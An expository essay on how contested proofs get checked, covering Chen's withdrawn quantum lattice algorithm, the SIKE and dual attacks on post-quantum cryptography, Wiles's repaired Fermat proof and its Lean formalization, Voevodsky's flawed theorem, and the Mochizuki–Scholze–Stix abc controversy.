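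Step 9 uses an operation called domain extension, which lengthens a pattern by copying it. For example, it turns ABC into ABCABCABC. This works if the longer pattern should repeat every three letters, but not if it should be ABCDEFGHI.

A much smaller version of the calculation shows what went wrong. Suppose a number *j* from 0 to 14 determines two coordinates. The first is the remainder when *j* is divided by 3, and the second is the remainder when *j* plus an unknown offset is divided by 5. The algorithm needs the first coordinate to hold *j* itself, not just its remainder, so that it can cancel an unwanted part of the amplitude that depends on *j*.

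If *j* is 7, the first coordinate is 1, the remainder when 7 is divided by 3. Domain extension replaces that coordinate with an equal combination of 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13, which all leave the same remainder, though only 7 is correct. The algorithm could use the second coordinate to distinguish 7 from the others only if it had the offset. For the other four numbers, it makes the wrong correction, so the final Fourier transform doesn't produce the intended equation.

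Chen wrote that it was "crucial to check" that the pattern repeats before extending it, and gave two arguments that it does. One correctly showed that the amplitude stays the same when *j* goes through a full cycle, which is 15 in the small example, but a full cycle returns every coordinate to its starting value. Domain extension changes only the first coordinate, so the amplitude has to repeat when that coordinate changes and the others stay fixed.

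On April 18, Chen added a note to page 37 identifying the bug. The amplitudes of |φ8.f⟩, the state just before the extension, needed to repeat with period *M*/2 but did not. *M*/2 is the length of the first coordinate's original range, which is 3 in the small example.

### Eight days of checking

Few people knew enough about both lattices and quantum algorithms to check the paper. About a week after it was released, Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher, wrote that he had asked the world's experts and none was ready to give a verdict. He called the paper a serious effort by a serious researcher but couldn't yet see intuitively why the algorithm would work. Green and Smart both said they weren't experts in quantum algorithms, and wrote mainly about what the result would mean if it was correct.

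Hans Heum, who worked somewhere between the two fields, started an online chat group to bring together specialists from both. He reported in the comments on Aaronson's post that 400 people had joined in two days, ten times as many as he had expected.

Another commenter asked whether an ordinary computer could simulate a very small case. Chen had simulated two-dimensional examples for some of his figures, but his illustration of the algorithm covered only Steps 1 to 8. Simulating Step 9 might have exposed the error. But a successful simulation wouldn't have shown that the algorithm worked for large lattices, because the theorem was about how the running time grows with *n*.

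Readers found smaller mistakes first. Gligoroski noticed that the paper gave the wrong sizes for Kyber's three versions, an error that didn't affect its conclusion. Smart noticed that a numerical example broke one of Chen's rules, which required a certain product to leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. The product in the example, 7 × 11 × 17 × 19 × 31, leaves 1. Smart suspected a typing error, and after corresponding with Chen he considered his difficulties with that part of the paper "somewhat solved".

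Omri Shmueli made a more serious objection in a note, ePrint 2024/583, where he claimed to have found a bug in the algorithm. Chen replied on his website that it wasn't a problem, while Green wrote that Chen seemed to have quickly addressed it. Shmueli's objection didn't invalidate the result. Anyone following the discussion that week could have seen both the published refutation and the reply without being able to judge between them.

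An earlier failed claim gave some reason to doubt Chen's, though it couldn't show whether Chen had also made a mistake. In 2016 Lior Eldar and Peter Shor, who invented the quantum algorithm for factoring, announced a quantum algorithm for a related lattice problem. According to a commenter on Aaronson's post, it seemed plausible for only a day or so, until Regev found a mistake.

On April 18, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick each told Chen about the error in Step 9. He announced the same day that he didn't know how to fix it and that his main claim no longer held.

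The dispute ended quickly partly because Wu and Vidick could point to one specific operation. Chen's paper stated exactly what that operation required, so nobody had to argue about the requirements. Chen also understood the paper better than anyone and was willing to admit he was wrong. If the algorithm had been correct, confirming it would probably have taken much longer, because experts would have had to check all nine steps instead of finding one bad one.

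The Quantum Insider's *Scientists Spot Mistake in Proposed PQC-Cracking Algorithm* (2024) inferred that lattice encryption was safe, at least for the moment. It was as safe as it had been before Chen's paper appeared. Wu and Vidick had shown that Chen's proof failed, but not that LWE was hard for quantum computers, so another algorithm might still solve it.

### A proposed repair and another claimed attack

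Nobody has shown that Step 9 can't be repaired, so its error isn't known to be fatal. Zhang (2025), in *Exact Coset Sampling for Quantum Lattice Algorithms*, proposed a replacement and called it "fully correct". Zhang's method cancels the unknown offsets by taking differences between shifted copies of the state, instead of copying the pattern. This would address the right problem, since the offset kept Chen's algorithm from recovering *j*. But even a correct replacement would restore Chen's theorem only if it fits the state that Step 8 produces and the first eight steps are right. The discovery of the bug in 2024 had made checking those steps less urgent.

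Daniel Simon, known for an early quantum algorithm that bears his name, commented on Aaronson's post in April 2024 that he had expected a result like Chen's for years. Lattice problems were already known to reduce to the dihedral coset problem, which involves finding a hidden shift from quantum states. Regev had a quantum method for a closely related problem, but it required solving subset sum, which means choosing numbers from a list that add up to a given total. Simon pointed out that the method needed this only to clean up leftover data at the end, so he didn't think the obstacle was fundamental. Greg Kuperberg, who had devised a slower algorithm for the dihedral problem, replied that the difficulty connecting it to lattices might have a deep mathematical cause.

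*A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026), a draft dated July 31, 2026, claimed a way to erase the leftover data without solving subset sum. fprox wrote in *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* that the result would have affected the standardized versions of both Kyber and Dilithium. The article's title now includes an update answering "No!"

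### SIKE: an attack anyone could run

Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru's attack on another encryption scheme, SIKE, was much easier to confirm. SIKE was also meant to resist quantum computers, but it relied on elliptic curves rather than lattices. Its security depended on the difficulty of finding a secret route from one curve to another, and the scheme required users to publish where that route sent certain points. In early July 2022, NIST selected SIKE for further study. At the end of that month, Castryck and Decru showed how to recover the route from those points, using a theorem Ernst Kani had published in 1997.

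They also published a program that recovered a key for SIKE's smallest proposed version in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor. A skeptic could generate a new key, give the program only the public part and see whether it found the secret. Checking the answer required no knowledge of Kani's theorem, because anyone who has the secret can recompute the public key and compare it with the original. Other researchers soon rewrote the attack in free software, and SIKE's designers acknowledged that the scheme was insecure.

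The working program was enough to show that SIKE was insecure, even though the explanation of the program's speed still rested partly on unproved assumptions. A gap in that explanation would not have stopped the program from recovering keys. The proof was the only evidence that Chen's algorithm worked, so a gap in it would leave the claim unsupported.

### Dual attacks and an assumption nobody can test at full size

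Some claimed attacks could run on ordinary computers but would take far too long to finish. In April 2022, MATZOV, the Israeli military's encryption center, published an improved dual attack on LWE. MATZOV estimated that the attack brought Kyber and Dilithium below the security levels NIST required.

In the earlier example, doubling the first altered hint and subtracting the other two cancels both *x* and *y*. Doing the same to the published answers gives 2 × 14 − 16 − 9 = 3. This result is a combination of only the errors, so it tends to be small. If the answers had been random, it could have been any value modulo 17.

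In a dual attack, the attacker guesses part of the secret, removes its effect from the hints and calculates combinations like this one. The results tend to be small if the guess is right and look random if it is wrong. Each combination provides very little evidence, so the attacker scores each guess by adding up an enormous number of them.

MATZOV's estimate treated the combinations as independent, like separate coin tosses. They aren't, because they all come from the same lattice, and many are sums or differences of others. The assumption might still be accurate enough for a typical guess. But the attacker has to pick out the right guess from an astronomical number of wrong ones, so the attack's success depends on how often a wrong guess gets an exceptionally high score. If this happens once in 2¹⁰⁰ guesses, no experiment will ever observe it.

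In 2023 Léo Ducas and Ludo Pulles argued that the assumption fails where the attack needs it. With so many wrong guesses, some should by chance fit the lattice better than the right one, yet the analysis predicted that the attack would still find the right one. In their experiments on small lattices, high scores for wrong guesses at first became rarer about as fast as the analysis predicted, but then their frequency leveled off. Ducas and Pulles concluded that MATZOV and others had probably greatly overestimated the attack's chance of success.

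They had found a flaw in the argument for the attack, which, as with Chen's paper, left open whether a similar attack could work. Other researchers have since analyzed dual attacks without the independence assumption. In 2025 Kévin Carrier and three colleagues presented a modified version of MATZOV's attack, supported by smaller experiments. They estimated that it would put the smallest version of Kyber 3.5 bits below NIST's target of 143 bits, meaning an attack would take about one-eleventh of the computation the target requires. They estimated a shortfall of about 12 bits for the two larger versions.

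These estimates also depend on how one counts the work of searching and storing huge lists of vectors, which cryptographers still debate. Even at the lower figure, breaking the smallest version of Kyber would take about 2¹³⁹ operations. That is far beyond any existing computer, so Kyber's users are in no immediate danger, and nobody can settle the argument by running the attack.

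## Wiles and Voevodsky: a gap that was repaired and an error that could not be located

Chen gave up his claim on the day he learned about the error, because two experts had shown him which step failed and why. Andrew Wiles also knew which step of his 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was in doubt, but for a year neither he nor anyone else could tell whether it could be justified. In 1998 another mathematician announced a counterexample to a theorem that Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky had published in 1991, but he couldn't find the mistake in their proof, and Voevodsky went on believing the theorem for another 15 years.

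### The bound Wiles needed

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. On June 23, 1993, at the end of three lectures in Cambridge, England, Wiles announced that he could prove it.

Wiles's proof was about elliptic curves, which are given by certain cubic equations. An elliptic curve is modular if the number of solutions its equation has modulo each prime follows a pattern that comes from a modular form, an unusually symmetric function. Mathematicians already knew that a counterexample to Fermat's theorem would produce an elliptic curve that isn't modular. Proving that every curve of that type is modular would therefore rule out a counterexample.

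To do this he compared two collections of algebraic data. The first contained everything that a curve of the right kind could produce, and the second, which lay inside it, contained only what modular forms produce. If the first was no bigger than the second, the two would coincide and the curve would have to be modular. The comparison depended on the size of a finite group called a Selmer group, for which Wiles needed an exact upper limit. A limit that was too high by even a small factor would have left room for a curve that wasn't modular.

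As Rubin and Silverberg explain in *A report on Wiles' Cambridge lectures*, Wiles planned to get this limit with a method Kolyvagin had introduced about five years earlier. The method requires an Euler system, a large family of related algebraic objects, with one for each suitable prime or product of primes. Each object restricts the Selmer group a little more.

Nick Katz, a colleague of Wiles's at Princeton, spent that summer checking the manuscript line by line and emailing Wiles about anything he couldn't follow. Wiles usually answered quickly. Near the end of August, Katz asked about the Euler system. Wiles sent an explanation and then a second one, but neither satisfied Katz. A better explanation wouldn't have helped, because Wiles hadn't fully constructed the Euler system.

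Other mathematicians later took this approach further, but according to *On the adjoint Selmer groups of semi-stable elliptic curves* (2024), it got only through the first step of Kolyvagin's procedure, which isn't enough for an exact limit on the group's size. Such a step can show, for example, that multiplying any element of the group by 9 gives zero, but a group with that property could have 9, 81 or 729 elements.

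In December 1993 Wiles announced that his calculation of the limit was incomplete and that he expected to finish it soon. Nobody could show that he was wrong to expect this. The limit was probably correct, since it fitted a conjecture that number theorists widely believed, so a counterexample was unlikely. Skeptics could have tried to prove that no Euler system of the required kind existed, but that might have been as hard as constructing one. The months that passed without a repair didn't settle the question either, because hard problems often take months whether or not they have a solution.

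### The way around it

Wiles worked on the gap alone, then with his former student Richard Taylor. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, he was close to giving up when he realized that an approach he had discarded could fix the proof. He realized this on September 19, 1994.

Wiles and Taylor's new argument used sets of extra primes instead of an Euler system. They loosened the conditions on their two collections at those primes. Both collections grew, but the choice of primes kept the growth under control. They repeated this with primes that met increasingly strict requirements and uncovered a regular structure that was hard to see in the original collections. That structure gave them the limit they needed.

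Kenneth Ribet, who had proved the link between Fermat's equation and modular curves, wrote in *Galois representations and modular forms* that the new method avoided the Euler system. He also wrote that Fermat's "Theorem" was still a conjecture as long as the gap remained. Wiles's paper and a shorter one with Taylor, 129 pages in all, came out in May 1995.

Katz had been right about the gap. Wiles proved the theorem, as he had believed he could, though not in the way he expected. The repair left open whether anyone could have completed the Euler system, and in 2024 specialists were still studying what could be done with Wiles's original materials. The 2024 paper builds a related structure, called a Stark system, that gives more information about these Selmer groups, but it leaves open whether the Stark system comes from an Euler system.

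### The theorem in Lean

In August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude wrote the first complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Dozens of Claude agents worked for 11 days with little human direction and produced about 13 million lines of code. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes their proof, which follows a 1995 exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor and is therefore a version of the repaired proof. The agents proved on the first day that the extra primes Wiles and Taylor needed exist, but they didn't finish showing that the two collections coincide until the last minute of the run.

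Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project at Imperial College London to formalize the theorem, compiled the code and confirmed that Lean accepts it. He wrote in Xena Project's *FLT* (2026) that we learn "essentially nothing" mathematically from it, because he was already 99.9 percent sure the proof was right. A second checker, written independently of Lean's own, also accepted the code. This is reassuring because Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) revealed a bug that had let Lean accept a bogus proof of the same theorem.

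The formalization confirms that the 1994 repair works, at least in the restricted form that Fermat's theorem requires. It provides no information about the Euler system, which it never uses. Anyone formalizing the 1993 manuscript would have had to put a placeholder where the construction was incomplete. Lean's placeholder, the word "sorry", looks the same whether the missing step is true, false or just very hard.

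### Simpson's sphere

Topologists often treat two shapes as the same if one can be deformed into the other. Alexander Grothendieck had proposed that algebraic objects called ∞-groupoids could describe every shape up to deformation. An ∞-groupoid records the points of a shape, the paths between points, the deformations of one path into another, the deformations between those deformations, and so on.

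Kapranov and Voevodsky claimed in 1991 that a relatively simple kind, the strict ∞-groupoid, was enough. In a strict ∞-groupoid, the rules for combining pieces hold exactly. For example, combining *a* with *b* and then combining the result with *c* gives the same thing as combining *a* with the combination of *b* and *c*. In a weak ∞-groupoid, the two results only have to be deformable into each other.

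Carlos Simpson argued in *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids* (1998) that no strict ∞-groupoid describes the ordinary sphere. The main idea uses a two-by-two grid of deformations. Let *a* and *b* be deformations from a path that stays at one point back to that same path. They can be combined side by side or one above the other, and in a strict ∞-groupoid, combining the rows of the grid first gives exactly the same result as combining the columns first.

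If *a* is in the top left corner, *b* is in the bottom right, and "do nothing" is in the other two, combining the rows first gives *a* above *b*. Combining the columns first gives *a* beside *b*, with *a* on the left. If *a* is instead in the top right corner and *b* in the bottom left, combining the rows first still gives *a* above *b*, but combining the columns first gives *b* on the left and *a* on the right. Both side-by-side arrangements therefore equal *a* above *b*, so they equal each other.

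On a sphere, *a* and *b* can change places too, but only by sliding past each other, and sliding clockwise is not equivalent to sliding counterclockwise. This difference is part of the sphere's structure, but a strict ∞-groupoid can't represent it, because there the two arrangements are already identical and nothing slides. Simpson used this to show that if a strict ∞-groupoid did describe the sphere, the sphere would have a kind of three-dimensional structure (a nonzero cohomology class) that a two-dimensional surface can't have.

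Mathematicians had known similar results for years, but Kapranov and Voevodsky had some reason to think these didn't apply to their work. One result used a narrower definition of strict groupoids, in which every piece has an exact inverse. Another assumed the standard method of turning a groupoid into a shape, while Kapranov and Voevodsky had invented their own. Simpson's argument covered any method that preserves the shape's homotopy groups, which are algebraic measurements of its holes.

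Kapranov and Voevodsky had claimed in two propositions that their construction did preserve them. Simpson therefore concluded only that if those two propositions are true, the main result is false. He suspected an error in how they handled the "do nothing" pieces, but he couldn't point to a wrong step.

### Why the counterexample didn't convince Voevodsky

In his talk slides, *Univalent Foundations*, Voevodsky (2014) recalled that he and Kapranov had already considered a similar criticism and convinced each other that it didn't apply. He was sure they were right until the fall of 2013. He called the situation outrageous and explained that because Simpson hadn't found a mistake in their proof, it wasn't clear whether the mistake was in their paper or in Simpson's counterexample. He added that he and Kapranov had strong reputations by then, so although other mathematicians stopped using the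 theorem, nobody challenged them about it.

Kapranov and Voevodsky had claimed that every shape has a matching strict ∞-groupoid, and Simpson offered the sphere as a shape that has none. A counterexample is usually a critic's best evidence, but this one couldn't be confirmed by looking at the sphere, because it took a proof to rule out every possible strict ∞-groupoid. Simpson's proof used the same specialized definitions as the paper it contradicted, so the few people able to check it were largely those able to check the original theorem.

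Voevodsky knew the subject as well as almost anyone, so lack of expertise can't explain why he himself held out. He had a proof he trusted and had already dismissed an objection much like Simpson's. He would have found it harder to dismiss a faulty line in his own paper.

Even people who sided with Simpson wanted to know where the mistake was. Simon Henry wrote in *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category* (2017) that mathematicians had largely accepted Simpson's paper as the correct one, but that as far as he knew the location of the mistake was still unclear. He came to think that Kapranov and Voevodsky had underestimated how complicated the diagrams in their argument could be.

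Hadzihasanovic (2020), in *Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories*, traced the mistake to one sentence in the proof of Lemma 3.4. According to that sentence, a series of elementary moves, such as regrouping pieces or adding and removing trivial ones, always leads from one diagram to another, but Hadzihasanovic gave an example where no such series exists. He also proved a version of the main result from the first half of the paper, which Simpson's argument had left in doubt. His work came 29 years after the paper appeared and 22 years after Simpson showed that its conclusion was false.

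By then Voevodsky had spent years promoting computer proof checking, partly because of mistakes in his own work. Simpson was one of the few mathematicians who had worked on it before him. If each side had formalized its argument, a sound checker would have rejected at least one of the arguments and shown where it failed. In 1998, though, formalizing either one would have been an enormous project.

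### When a gap is fatal

An unjustified step is enough to establish that a proof has a gap, but showing that the gap is fatal requires either a counterexample to the theorem or a proof that the method can't work. Katz had shown that Wiles's proof had a gap, and a year of failed repairs was only weak evidence that the gap was fatal. Simpson had shown that no repair to the proof of Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem could work, even though he hadn't found the gap.

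A counterexample to one step of a proof doesn't refute the theorem. On the third day of the Fermat run, a Claude agent had assumed that the coefficients of certain functions have bounded denominators, meaning denominators that can't grow without limit. After another agent objected, the first worked out an example in which the denominators were ever higher powers of a prime, and abandoned its plan. But it noted that the statement it had been trying to prove might still be true.

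Voevodsky's slides describe two cases in which mathematicians saved the results after a step in the proof failed. In 1986 Spencer Bloch published an influential paper, and Andrei Suslin soon found a mistake in it. Mathematicians couldn't fix the original proof, and Bloch didn't make a new one public until 1993. The new proof replaced a single paragraph with 30 pages, and others took many more years to accept it as correct.

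The other case was a paper Voevodsky wrote in the early 1990s. Several groups of mathematicians studied it in seminars and used it in their own work without noticing an error. In 1999 and 2000 he lectured on it while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step, and Voevodsky discovered that a key lemma couldn't be saved as stated. He proved a weaker, more complicated lemma that was enough for every application, and published the correction in 2006. In both cases mathematicians agreed that the original step had failed, but they still disagree about whether a step fails in Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture.

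## The disputed step in Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture

In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a mathematician at Kyoto University, released four papers in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing with Mochizuki one step that they thought failed, but neither side convinced the other. In July 2026 a team of specialists who had studied the theory behind the proof for more than a year still couldn't tell whether the proof had a gap there or whether they didn't understand it well enough.

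### Sums with few primes

The conjecture is about sums *a* + *b* = *c* of positive whole numbers that share no prime factor. In 1 + 8 = 9, the only primes that divide any of the three numbers are 2 and 3, and their product, 6, is less than 9. The product is usually larger than *c*, as in 5 + 16 = 21, where the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7 and their product is 210. According to Quanta Magazine's *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture* (2018), only seven of the 3,044 such sums with *a* and *b* between 1 and 100 have a product smaller than *c*.

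There are still infinitely many exceptions. In 1 + 80 = 81 the product is 30, in 1 + 728 = 729 it is 546, and every higher power of 9 gives another. But the conjecture claims that raising the product to any fixed power greater than 1 leaves only finitely many. For example, 1 + 8 = 9 is still an exception with a power of 1.2, which turns its product of 6 into about 8.6, but not with a power of 1.25, which gives about 9.4.

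The conjecture allows a finite number of exceptions but sets no maximum, so no single sum can refute it. A skeptic therefore couldn't test Mochizuki's proof by having a computer search for a counterexample.

### Six years without a named error

Mochizuki's papers set out a theory he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT. They run to more than 500 pages and rely on about 500 pages of his earlier work. Readers found pages-long definitions, then long theorems whose proofs contained little more than a statement that the result followed from the definitions.

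Someone who couldn't see why a statement followed had no easy way to tell whether the proof had a gap or they had failed to understand it, because the missing explanation might be somewhere else in the thousand pages. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, wrote in 2017 that mathematicians were very reluctant to claim a problem because they couldn't point to a definitive error. O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, had argued that this was the wrong test because people who claim a proof are responsible for convincing other mathematicians, who have no duty to work it out for themselves.

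After a workshop on IUT in Oxford in late 2015, Brian Conrad of Stanford published a report on how little the audience had understood. Within days, three mathematicians wrote to him separately to say that they had followed the papers as far as Corollary 3.12, in the third paper, and then got stuck. The fact that all three got stuck in the same place suggests that the trouble is in the text, but it doesn't show that the corollary is false or that nobody could prove it.

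Scholze was one of the three. He had read the papers soon after they came out, when he was 24, and believed the proof was flawed, but he mostly kept out of the discussion. In late 2017, a rumor spread that a journal had accepted the papers. Scholze commented on a blog post by Calegari that the corollary's proof made no sense to him beyond a certain diagram, a comment Quanta Magazine quotes. A colleague of Mochizuki's offered to arrange a meeting, and Scholze asked Stix, an expert in Mochizuki's own field, to come with him. Yuichiro Hoshi, who works with Mochizuki, joined the discussions.

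### What Corollary 3.12 asserts

Mathematicians already knew how to turn the abc conjecture into a question about elliptic curves, the cubic equations Wiles used to prove Fermat's theorem. Each curve has a size *Q* and a quantity *D*. *Q* is large when the curve's primes repeat many times, as 2 does in 8, while *D* depends roughly on which primes occur, not on how often they repeat. To prove the conjecture, Mochizuki needed to show that *Q* can't be much larger than a bound set by *D*.

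His method uses a number *q* that belongs to the curve, and certain powers of it: *q*, *q*⁴, *q*⁹ and so on up to a limit set by a large prime number. If *q* has size *Q*, these powers have sizes *Q*, 4*Q*, 9*Q* and, in general, *j*²*Q*. As Scholze and Stix explain in *Why abc is still a conjecture*, Corollary 3.12 amounts approximately to this inequality:

−*Q* ≤ the average of (*jD* − *j*²*Q*)

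Suppose *j* takes only the values 1 and 2. The average of *j* is 1.5 and the average of *j*² is 2.5, so −*Q* ≤ 1.5*D* − 2.5*Q*. This simplifies to *Q* ≤ *D*, the kind of limit Mochizuki needs. Without the factor *j*², the inequality becomes −*Q* ≤ 1.5*D* − *Q*. Then *Q* cancels, leaving 0 ≤ 1.5*D*, which is true of every curve and does not limit *Q*.

Theorem 3.11 should make it possible to compare *q* with its powers. Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, illustrates the idea with two copies of the whole numbers, where each number in one copy corresponds to its *N*th power in the other. If *N* is 2, then 3 corresponds to 9 and 5 to 25. This correspondence preserves multiplication. For example, 3 × 5 = 15, and 9 × 25 is the square of 15. It doesn't preserve addition, because 3 + 5 = 8, but 9 + 25 = 34, which isn't the square of 8. Mochizuki measures a number's size by its logarithm,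 which the correspondence multiplies by *N*.

Mochizuki wants to describe the powers in one copy using only information that both copies share. The description is partly imprecise, so it produces a set of possibilities instead of one answer. Joshi (2023) calls the construction of this set the centerpiece of the corollary in *Construction of Arithmetic Teichmuller spaces II*. If the set contains the original *q*, then *q* can't be larger than the set.

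In the simplified picture, this would mean that a size *h* equals *N* times itself, apart from an error of at most *E*. Then *Nh* ≤ *h* + *E*, so *h* is at most *E*/(*N* − 1), and the apparent contradiction *h* = *Nh* becomes a limit on *h*. This argument can't work for ordinary whole numbers, which have no largest size, but Mochizuki claims that it works for the richer objects he attaches to elliptic curves.

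### Where the factor disappears

Scholze and Stix objected that each copy has its own number line for measuring sizes, and that an inequality is meaningless until all the sizes are on one line. In Kyoto they drew a diagram of the lines and the ways of matching them. The lines can all be matched consistently in a natural way, but then the link between the copies only renames an object from *q*⁴ or *q*⁹ to *q*. The object has size *Q* under either name, so the factor *j*² drops out and the inequality is empty.

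Mochizuki could put the factor back by stretching one of the lines, but then the result would depend on the route through the diagram. For *j* = 3, a length of 1 could become 9 after going around it. Stix compared this to the staircase in Escher's picture, where people keep climbing and end up below where they started.

Scholze and Stix presented this argument at the end of the fourth day. On the fifth and last day, Mochizuki answered that the lines do match once one allows for the blurring. They wrote that the blurring would then have to be at least about as large as the biggest of the factors *j*², which would make the inequality useless.

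Scholze and Stix concluded that there was no proof and that small changes wouldn't rescue the strategy. If so, the flaw would rule out Mochizuki's method rather than leave a gap that could be filled. Kiran Kedlaya, a number theorist who had studied the papers in depth, was more cautious. He told Quanta that they had found a way the argument couldn't possibly work, so a correct argument would have to do something different and much more subtle.

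### Which simplifications are allowed

Scholze and Stix removed most of Mochizuki's terminology and treated many copies of the same object as one. They called some of these simplifications radical and gave four "excuses" for them. They said that Mochizuki had accepted some of the simplifications and had agreed that talking at this level didn't obscure the ideas, but that he hadn't been able to explain why the more drastic ones weren't allowed. They were also certain that the problem would remain if someone restored all the details.

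Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had treated objects as identical when his theory requires them to be distinct. In his illustration, merging the two copies of the whole numbers turns the correspondence between 3 and 9 into the false statement that 3 equals 9. According to a reader who compared the documents in the comments on Woit's *Scholze and Stix on the Mochizuki Proof* (2018), Mochizuki doesn't dispute that the simplified argument fails to prove the conjecture. He takes this as evidence that the simplification is wrong.

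A spiral staircase shows how such a disagreement can arise. From directly above, it looks like a circle, and someone who treats it as one will conclude that a person who climbs one full turn is both back at the start and higher up, which is impossible. The mistake is to treat two steps that are one floor apart as the same step. But if the staircase really is a flat circle with a different floor number painted on each step, removing the numbers loses nothing, and the claim that people climb it is false. Mochizuki believes that his labels mark real differences, while Scholze and Stix believe that they are like the painted numbers.

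Scholze and Stix have good reasons to think so. Mochizuki himself proved that the algebraic groups he uses in place of curves determine those curves completely. Replacing a curve with its group therefore adds no freedom, and Scholze and Stix couldn't find any point where the proof needed the groups. The corollary also compares two ordinary real numbers, so Mochizuki has to bring the separate number lines together at some stage.

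Under Scholze and Stix's simplifications, Theorem 3.11 remains true but becomes trivial. They conclude that the hard inequality in Corollary 3.12 can't follow from it. Mochizuki considers the corollary fairly easy to derive and thinks the real work is in the theorem, so in his view a version that makes the theorem trivial leaves that work out.

In *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*, Mochizuki (2025) complains that his critics have never proved, or even stated precisely, how their version relates to his theory. He is right that their certainty isn't a proof. But to supply one, they would need a precise account of the original step, which they say is missing. Mochizuki has the easier task, since he could name one inference that works with separate copies and fails when they are treated as one.

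A category theorist who commented on Woit's post asked why Mochizuki had written 41 pages instead of doing this. Other readers thought Mochizuki had made specific claims about what the simplified version lacks. A number theorist who spent about six hours with the documents found that Mochizuki hadn't addressed the main objection, which is that he confuses actual powers of *q* with abstract objects that only carry their names. The objection is therefore better supported than the proof, though nobody has shown that every way of filling in the step would fail.

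Peter Woit, who writes a blog at Columbia University, had never heard of experts publishing long, competing documents about whether one part of a technical proof was correct. He thought Scholze and Stix had done a referee's job and had no duty to keep working on the problem. Mochizuki says they have refused his many offers to talk further. His own manner can't have helped, since he wrote in 2018 that colleagues had reacted to Scholze and Stix's objections with disbelief and "bouts of laughter".

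### Joshi's third position

Kirti Joshi, a mathematician at the University of Arizona, believes that both sides are wrong. He argues by analogy with surfaces. Gluing together the opposite edges of a square makes the surface of a doughnut, and so does gluing together those of a long, thin rectangle. Topologists regard the two results as the same surface, but they have different complex structures, which determine angles. If the copies in Mochizuki's theory differ in a similar way, mathematicians cannot simply treat them as identical.

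Joshi (2024) writes in *Construction of Arithmetic Teichmuller Spaces III* that the proof depends on the existence of many such structures, and that Mochizuki claimed this without establishing it. Joshi credits Scholze and Stix with pointing out the problem first. But in his final report on the controversy, he writes that they then argued, incorrectly, that many such structures can't exist.

Joshi says in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025) that his own series of papers supplies a robust version of the theory. If he is right, Mochizuki's published proof was incomplete, but the strategy can work. Joshi had argued in *The status of the Scholze-Stix Report* (2024) that people should reject the proof only after they completely understand its ideas. That standard is hard for critics to meet when they can't follow Mochizuki's explanations.

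Mochizuki doesn't want Joshi's help. In his 2025 report he compares Joshi's preprints to the "hallucinations" of ChatGPT and argues that Joshi isn't a professional in either of the fields they concern. He also repeats another mathematician's description of Joshi's central term as "linguistic trickery". The objections in the report's opening sections are mostly about Joshi's qualifications and his failure to go through journals, and they give an outsider no way to check whether his structures exist. Joshi sent a version of his fourth paper to Mochizuki and Scholze in November 2024. He hasn't persuaded the wider field either. In August 2026 Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* reported that most specialists still regarded the conjecture as open.

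### Publication in Kyoto

Mochizuki's papers appeared in 2021 in Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences, his institute's journal. He was the journal's editor-in-chief, as Spektrum's *Streit unter Mathematikern* noted. Editors usually withdraw from decisions about their own work, so his position alone doesn't show that the review was unfair. Calegari had called the arrangement "poor optics" when the rumor of acceptance first spread, and complained that abc was "a theorem in Kyoto but a conjecture everywhere else".

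When the journal announced its decision in April 2020, Scholze told Nature that his judgment hadn't changed at all, and Kedlaya saw little change in the community's opinion. Woit's *Latest on abc* quotes both. The editors knew about the objections but apparently didn't intend to reveal which responses they had considered. In *Why the Szpiro Conjecture is Still a Conjecture*, Woit wrote that the editors were in effect claiming to have convincing evidence against Scholze that they had to keep confidential.

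Scholze later reviewed the published papers and called the theory in them "clearly insufficient to prove the ABC conjecture". The abstract has since replaced his review, according to a post in the forum thread *Shinichi Mochizuki's ABC Conjecture and Replication Crisis in Maths*.

Mochizuki cites peer review as evidence that IUT is well established, and says that mathematicians have verified it countless times since 2012. Ivan Fesenko, a supporter, had put the number at 30 or more by 2018. These verifications would be impressive if the readers had started out doubtful and could explain the disputed step to other doubters. But seminar groups had also studied Voevodsky's faulty paper without noticing the error, and Conrad said in 2017 that nobody outside Mochizuki's circle would vouch for the proof, even off the record.

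### The attempt to settle it in Lean

Mochizuki now hopes that Lean will help, mainly as a way to communicate the logic of IUT, which he considers simple. He wants a record of it that nobody can misinterpret. His April 2026 progress report divides the work into five stages, beginning with the inference from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12 and ending with the numerical estimates. His group was then early in the first stage.

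To write the code, Mochizuki moved part of the corollary's proof into an intermediate statement, "Theorem 3.11.5", which appears nowhere in the four papers. The group had skeletal Lean code for the inference from that statement to the corollary and was still working on the part of the proof before it. Mochizuki says the code records the logic of this final portion in a form that nobody can deny, but needs more detail before he can release it publicly.

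Even if Lean accepts the code, the result will depend on what Theorem 3.11.5 assumes. Lean would accept a proof that 91 has no divisors except 1 and itself if the programmer supplied the false premise "91 is prime". If the disputed comparison is part of Theorem 3.11.5, the code can't show that the comparison is valid. Critics can check this only when they can read the code and see how Mochizuki proves the premise.

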